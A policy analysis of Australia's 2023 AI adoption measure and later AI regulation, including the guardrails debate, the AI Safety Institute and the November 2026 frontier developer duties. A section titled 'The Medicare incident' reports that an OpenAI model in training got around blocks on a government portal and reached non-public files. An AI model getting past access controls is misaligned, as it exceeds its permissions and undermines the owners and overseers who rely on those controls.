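SMEC AI launched a free national telephone line in Melbourne on 22 July 2026, at an event with the National AI Centre. Callers describe a business problem to an AI voice agent, which identifies itself as AI at the start. The agent asks a set series of questions and suggests general kinds of AI that might help. Callers then receive a written summary by text message and can book a time with a SMEC AI staff member (Gupta 2026, *Confused about AI*).

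The phone line addresses a difficulty described by SMEC AI's managing director, Andrew Lai, who said small businesses stall "because they don't know where to start". A call takes less effort than an application or a workshop, and a regional firm can make one as easily as a firm in Melbourne.

The safeguards are sensible for a service of this kind. According to Tarre (2026), in *SMEC AI launches national line to aid SME AI adoption*, SMEC AI tested the line before launch, keeps a log of every summary and takes no commission from the providers it mentions. The service offers general information, not legal, financial or other professional advice. But a caller who knows little about AI will find it hard to notice a poor suggestion, so the option of talking to a person is important.

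Lai called the line a front door for "every small business in the country", and Haller described SMEC AI as serving businesses in all industries. Both descriptions are broader than the instrument, which covers only SMEs that trade internationally or across state borders. The eligibility rules may not apply to general information by phone in the same way as to a funded consultation, but firms should check whether they qualify before counting on further help.

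The line opened two years after SMEC AI's grant began and less than 14 months before the grant was due to end. Neither launch report includes the number of calls, and it was too early for a call count to be informative.

The program's future beyond 2027 is uncertain. ARM Hub (2025) welcomed the government's National AI Plan in December 2025, saying the plan kept the $17 million program and brought coordination of the centres under the National AI Centre. But the department's August 2026 list shows no extra money for the ARM Hub, SMEC AI and elevenM grants, which all still end in September 2027.

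### Why adoption surveys cannot show the program's effect

In research from November 2025, Deloitte Access Economics found that about two-thirds of Australian small and medium businesses used AI in some form, but only about 5% of those users were close to using its full potential. More than half of SME workforces had basic or novice familiarity with AI, and about a third of the businesses not using it said they did not know where to start. SMEC AI used this research to make the case for its telephone line, but the figures measure AI use among businesses generally, not the number of clients the program helped.

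These figures support the case for advice, but they do not show that the centres provided it well. AI tools became cheaper and better over the same period, and software companies added them to products that small firms already had, so adoption would have risen without the centres. A firm can also count as an AI user if one employee drafts emails with a chatbot, which has little to do with the program's goal of safe and productive use.

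The program is also too small to show up in national figures on AI use. Australia has more than two million small businesses. If the four centres had helped 10,000 of them, at an average of about $1,600 in grant money each, and every one had started using AI as a result, the national rate would have risen by less than half a percentage point.

A useful test would compare the centres' clients with similar firms that did not use them, before and after the help. Firms that applied for a place but did not get one would make a good comparison group, because they were also interested in AI. The National AI Centre's monthly SME survey could help if it included a question about using the centres, though a sample of ordinary size would probably include very few clients.

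Deloitte also estimated that the economy could gain about $44 billion a year if one in ten less advanced SMEs moved up one step on its scale of AI use. Amazon, which sells AI services, commissioned the modelling. The estimate does not measure what the centres achieved.

### A smaller version of an older plan

Critics focused on the program's size and its repeated announcements. In *Husic's $17 million AI déjà vu*, Jones pointed out that the program the minister presented in May 2024 was one he had already launched in December 2023. The complaint is fair about the money, but the choice of four centres was new.

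The Coalition's $44 million would have given each of its capability centres about $11 million. Labor's four centres received an average of $4.1 million, a little over a third as much. Applications for the earlier centres closed on 12 May 2022, nine days before the election, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Capability Centres Grants*, a notice from the regional development body RDA Northern Inland. Firms then had to wait another two years for Labor's first grants.

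The smaller budget may have suited a narrower job. Brookes, in *Govt gets moving on $17m plan for AI uptake centres*, described Labor's approach as more targeted and noted that the centres could be virtual. Online guidance and telephone advice cost less than laboratories and can reach firms far from a capital city, but they are less useful to a firm that needs an engineer on site for several weeks.

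Announcing the winners in *Free AI training and advice for small to medium businesses*, Husic argued that the centres would help small firms become more productive and develop new products "safely and responsibly". He pointed to the pandemic, when technology had kept many small businesses operating. The case for public money is reasonable, since small firms can rarely afford their own AI specialist and vendors who offer advice usually have something to sell. The government also chose centres and signed agreements with them, which the Coalition had not done. But its descriptions of the four centres leave out the client numbers and results needed to judge whether they were a good use of the money.

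## How the measure fits Australia's voluntary and proposed mandatory AI rules

The National AI Centre and the AI Adopt Centres could advise firms on AI but could not require anything of them. The government began separate work on binding rules three weeks after the 2023 Budget but had not turned them into law by late November 2026.

### The ethics principles and the 2023 consultation

When Labor announced the measure, Australia's main national guidance on AI was the eight AI Ethics Principles, which the Coalition government had published in November 2019. Their topics include fairness, privacy, reliability and accountability. Federal agencies must make their staff aware of the principles, but for private businesses they are only a benchmark (Mills 2026, *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*).

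On 1 June 2023 the government released a discussion paper on whether existing laws were adequate for AI. In the accompanying media release, *Safe and responsible AI*, Husic said Labor had "backed our commitment" to safe and responsible AI with $41 million in the Budget. He said the money was for "the responsible development of AI", and later called it an "investment in AI for industry". The second description is more accurate, because most of the money was for businesses that use AI rather than those that develop it. He did not mention that the government had paid for the package by redirecting older funds.

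At this stage the measure gave the minister something to point to while he asked the public about regulation.

### The January 2024 interim response

The consultation closed on 4 August 2023, and the Australian Government replied in January 2024. Almost all submitters wanted it to act, according to its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024). They broadly agreed that voluntary commitments were not enough for AI systems capable of causing harm. Industry groups preferred strengthening existing laws, while consumer groups and academics were more likely to want new ones.

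The government concluded that existing laws "likely do not adequately prevent AI-facilitated harms before they occur". For example, a patient injured by a faulty surgical robot can sue afterwards, but a preventive rule would require testing before the robot reached a hospital. The government said it would consider such rules for high-risk uses and largely leave alone low-risk ones, such as automating internal business processes.

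It also started work with industry on a voluntary standard, which could be ready sooner than a law. The National AI Centre published this as the Voluntary AI Safety Standard eight months later, but none of these steps placed a new duty on any company.

The Australian Government mentioned the 2023–24 Budget money only in a passage on spreading AI through the economy, where it called the money "investments in Australia's AI capability". Seven months earlier, Husic had cited the same money as evidence of a commitment to safety.

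### The September 2024 proposal for mandatory guardrails

On 5 September 2024, the day the voluntary standard came out, the department published a proposals paper called *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*. The department asked for comments on which AI should count as high-risk, what duties should apply, and what kind of law should impose them.

The department proposed to judge most AI by its intended or foreseeable use. An organisation would consider whether the use could harm people's rights, health, safety or legal position, or harm groups or society as a whole. It would then weigh how severe and widespread the harm could be. General-purpose models, which people can adapt to many tasks, would come under the guardrails without this test because nobody can foresee all their uses.

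The ten guardrails would have applied to both developers and deployers (organisations that use AI), with duties divided according to what each could control. The first nine were nearly the same as those in the voluntary standard.

The tenth guardrail would have required a conformity assessment to show that a system met the other nine. The developer, an outside assessor or a government body could have carried out the assessment, and a major change to the system would have required a new one.

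Under the proposed guardrails, if a recruitment firm with 15 staff bought software to rank job applicants, the use would probably have been high-risk because biased rankings could breach applicants' rights. The firm would have had to keep records, tell applicants about the software, give them a way to challenge the result and let a recruiter overrule it. A furniture retailer's chatbot for delivery questions would probably not have been covered. The proposal could therefore have applied to some of the businesses that the 2023 measure was meant to help, and the department asked how to reduce the burden on SMEs.

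The paper offered three ways to legislate.

| Option | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Domain-specific | Parliament adds the guardrails to existing laws, one area at a time | Slow, with a risk of gaps and inconsistent rules |
| 2. Framework law | A new law sets common definitions and guardrails, and existing regulators apply them through amended laws | Reaches only as far as the existing laws do |
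| 3. Whole-of-economy law | A single AI Act applies across all sectors, with its own enforcement | May duplicate existing duties |

### The arguments over the guardrails

A Senate committee on AI adoption chose the third option. The Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024) recommends a dedicated law for high-risk uses across the whole economy. The committee wanted to define high risk by principles, as the department had proposed, but to add a list of specific uses that would always count. It also wanted the list to name general-purpose models, including large language models. A small firm can check a list more quickly than it can apply a set of principles, though the list needs regular updating.

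In their *Dissenting report*, the committee's Coalition members, McGrath and Reynolds, accepted that AI was among the century's greatest policy challenges but argued that protections should not infringe on the opportunities it could bring.

The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, made the most influential case against the guardrails. In an interim report in August 2025, it estimated that AI could add more than $116 billion to the economy over a decade and warned that poorly designed rules could reduce the gain. It advised the government to finish reviewing the gaps in existing laws and to pause the mandatory guardrails until then. In its view, AI-specific rules should be a last resort, for harms that technology-neutral laws could not address.

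This order is sensible for familiar harms. Discrimination in hiring is already unlawful, whether it comes from a manager or a computer program. But rejected applicants are unlikely to complain if they do not know that software ranked the candidates, and without records it would be hard to prove what went wrong. The guardrails on notices and record-keeping would have made the existing law easier to use. The Commission's case is also weaker for the most capable general-purpose models, whose risks are harder to predict and do not fall clearly under one existing regulator.

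### The National AI Plan and the AI Safety Institute

Husic left the ministry in May 2025, and Tim Ayres became the minister responsible for industry. The government released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. By then, it had dropped the idea of a dedicated AI Act and chosen to rely on existing laws and voluntary standards, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*.

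The government responded to the Senate committee on 1 April 2026, about 16 months after the committee's final report. It wrote that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks, including privacy, consumer, workplace, anti-discrimination, corporations and online safety law (Australian Government, 2026). The plan added no duties for businesses using AI beyond those they already had.

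The main new safety body was the Australian AI Safety Institute, which Ayres (2025) announced the week before the plan, during the National AI Centre's AI Week. After its initial $29.8 million, it will receive $7.9 million a year from 2029–30. Its job is to test frontier AI models, share its findings with ministers and regulators, and cooperate with similar bodies overseas. The Australian Government stated that the institute "will not be a regulator", so it cannot fine a developer if it finds a dangerous flaw in a model.

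*AI Consumer safety priorities*, by Rowland, Wells and colleagues, reports that by July 2026 the institute had begun testing frontier systems, set up research with CSIRO, and completed a project with Gradient Institute on risks from groups of AI agents. The CSIRO research includes work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). CSIRO and Gradient Institute had both worked on the National AI Centre's guidance, but each was doing AI research before 2023, so the Budget measure deserves little credit for their expertise.

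### The July 2026 framework

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese changed course on 15 July 2026, when he created an Office of AI in his own department and promised legislated Australian Standards for AI. The initial standards were mainly about infrastructure. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton said large data centres would have to underwrite their own new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid and use water efficiently. They also promised that no company should train AI on Australian creative works without the artist's control. They expected the standards to become law in early 2027.

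Kimberlee Weatherall, who co-directs an AI governance centre at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that "merely aspiration and voluntary standards aren't doing a lot". She was commenting on the national approach as a whole, which included the guidance the 2023 measure had helped to support.

Later in July, ministers named five safety priorities, including a digital duty of care for technology companies, a second round of privacy reform and possible consumer rules on surveillance pricing, in which a retailer uses customer data to set prices. Henry Fraser, of the Queensland University of Technology's law school, welcomed the renewed energy but argued that most of the priorities were old initiatives that the government had neglected for months or years. Rowland and colleagues' own description of the priorities as building on "ongoing efforts" partly supports him.

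### The Medicare incident and the November 2026 plan

The push for binding rules on AI developers followed a security breach. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI model in training was researching public spending on medicines when it got around blocks on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service portal and reached non-public files. (Medicare is Australia's public health insurance system.) EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that the government said the model obtained no personal details, and that the data was aggregated and had since become public.

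The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not tell the government about the incident until September, when it emailed a general inbox that staff checked once a day. The government then ordered a rapid review. The incident cannot have prompted Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) says was set up on 20 August.

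The joint committee sent Albanese early advice in October. It wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies to report incidents and safety findings. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training those models in Australia. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the inquiry that the company would support mandatory incident reporting, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

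On 10 November Albanese announced six duties for frontier AI companies, which the government defines as developers of the most technologically advanced models. They would have to:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluation of the models
- notify the government quickly of incidents
- publish safety and security frameworks
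- keep up with the standards as technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties", working with the AI Safety Institute. The duties on independent evaluation and risk management resemble parts of the 2024 guardrails, which would also have covered general-purpose models. The government has thus revived a version of its earlier proposal for the largest developers, but not for organisations using AI for high-risk purposes.

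By late November the government had not published a bill. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) reported that the government had already established the regulator, but Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that establishing it would require legislation. According to So, the six duties are to go into the same law as the data centre and copyright standards. That suggests early 2027, the date ministers gave for those standards in July, but EconoTimes noted that the government had set no date for introducing the new duties. The government also had not set the size of the penalties or said how advanced a model must be for the duties to apply.

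The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of the rapid review, but some were only to consider a change, such as deadlines for reporting AI safety incidents or a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm. Accepting these commits the government to examining the ideas, but not to legislating.

Australia's future influence over foreign developers is uncertain. Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the Australian Council on AI Strategy, supported the standards but said the regulator would be effective only if Australia became part of the frontier AI supply chain. She wanted the country to attract the computing used to train models and saw copyright licensing as the main obstacle. Her argument is strongest for access to models before release, which a company can more easily refuse if it does no training in Australia. But a duty to report incidents could apply to any company that wants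 to sell in Australia.

The joint committee's final report, released later in November, contains more than 40 recommendations. The committee supported conditions on companies that train advanced models in Australia and wanted some computing capacity reserved for domestic use, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. It also proposed a permanent parliamentary committee on AI, and payment for creators whose work is used to train models. None of these recommendations is law, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

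### What the law requires of small businesses now

The planned duties would not apply to a retailer that buys a chatbot or a manufacturer that installs a camera system. Those firms are subject to general laws, most of which do not mention AI.

| Area of law | Main duty | How AI could lead to a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer law | Do not mislead customers | A chatbot invents a returns policy |
| Work health and safety | Manage risks to workers and consult them | Scheduling software sets an unsafe pace |
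| Anti-discrimination | Do not treat people unfairly on protected grounds | Ranking software marks down older applicants |
| Privacy | Handle personal information properly | Staff paste customer records into a public AI tool |

A more specific duty begins on 10 December 2026 under privacy amendments that Parliament passed in 2024. Organisations covered by the Privacy Act will have to explain in their privacy policies how they use computer programs to make, or substantially help make, decisions that could significantly affect a person. The policies must name the kinds of decisions and personal information involved. The recruitment firm's ranking software could fall under this rule.

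But the Privacy Act exempts most businesses with an annual turnover of $3 million or less, with exceptions such as health service providers. Many of the small firms the 2023 measure was meant to help will therefore not have to make the disclosure. Consumer, safety and discrimination laws have no such general exemption, so the National AI Centre's advice on testing and human control can help even very small firms comply with them.

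### Was the measure safety policy?

The measure can be read as preparing businesses for later regulation. The best evidence is that the voluntary guardrails overlap with the proposed mandatory ones. A firm that followed the voluntary standard in 2024 would have had much of the testing, record-keeping and risk management that the proposed law required. The government also planned the two sets of guardrails together, so that industry could start before Parliament acted.

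The dates weaken this account. The government announced the measure before it consulted the public on regulation, and more than a year before it proposed the guardrails. It is also unclear whether the 2023 money paid for the voluntary standard. The National AI Centre replaced that standard with simpler guidance in October 2025, and the government abandoned the guardrails weeks later. Firms that had prepared for them had better practices as a result, but there was no new law for them to comply with.

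The other reading is that the government promoted adoption and left safety to goodwill. The spending and the government's own classification both support the first half of this reading. All $17 million of the grant program was for helping firms take up AI, and the centre devoted to safe use received the smallest grant. In April 2026 the government listed the National AI Centre and the AI Adopt Centres under "AI capability and adoption", and the AI Safety Institute under "AI safety and regulation".

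A business that harms someone with AI can still face a lawsuit or action by a regulator, but the government left preventive steps voluntary. A firm could take the free advice and skip the testing, and no official would check unless something went wrong.

The measure is best described as adoption policy with a responsible-use component. It could reduce mistakes by businesses using AI, such as a wrong answer about a warranty or an unfair ranking of applicants. It had almost no way to influence how a frontier developer trains or secures a model, which is where the Medicare incident began.

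In 2026, the joint committee backed a safety regulator for developers and separately recommended more help with productivity for small businesses, along with campaigns to explain the benefits of AI to them. According to Dynamic Business, the committee found that SMEs wanted to use AI more but lacked the money and capacity. The government had set out to address much the same problem in May 2023.
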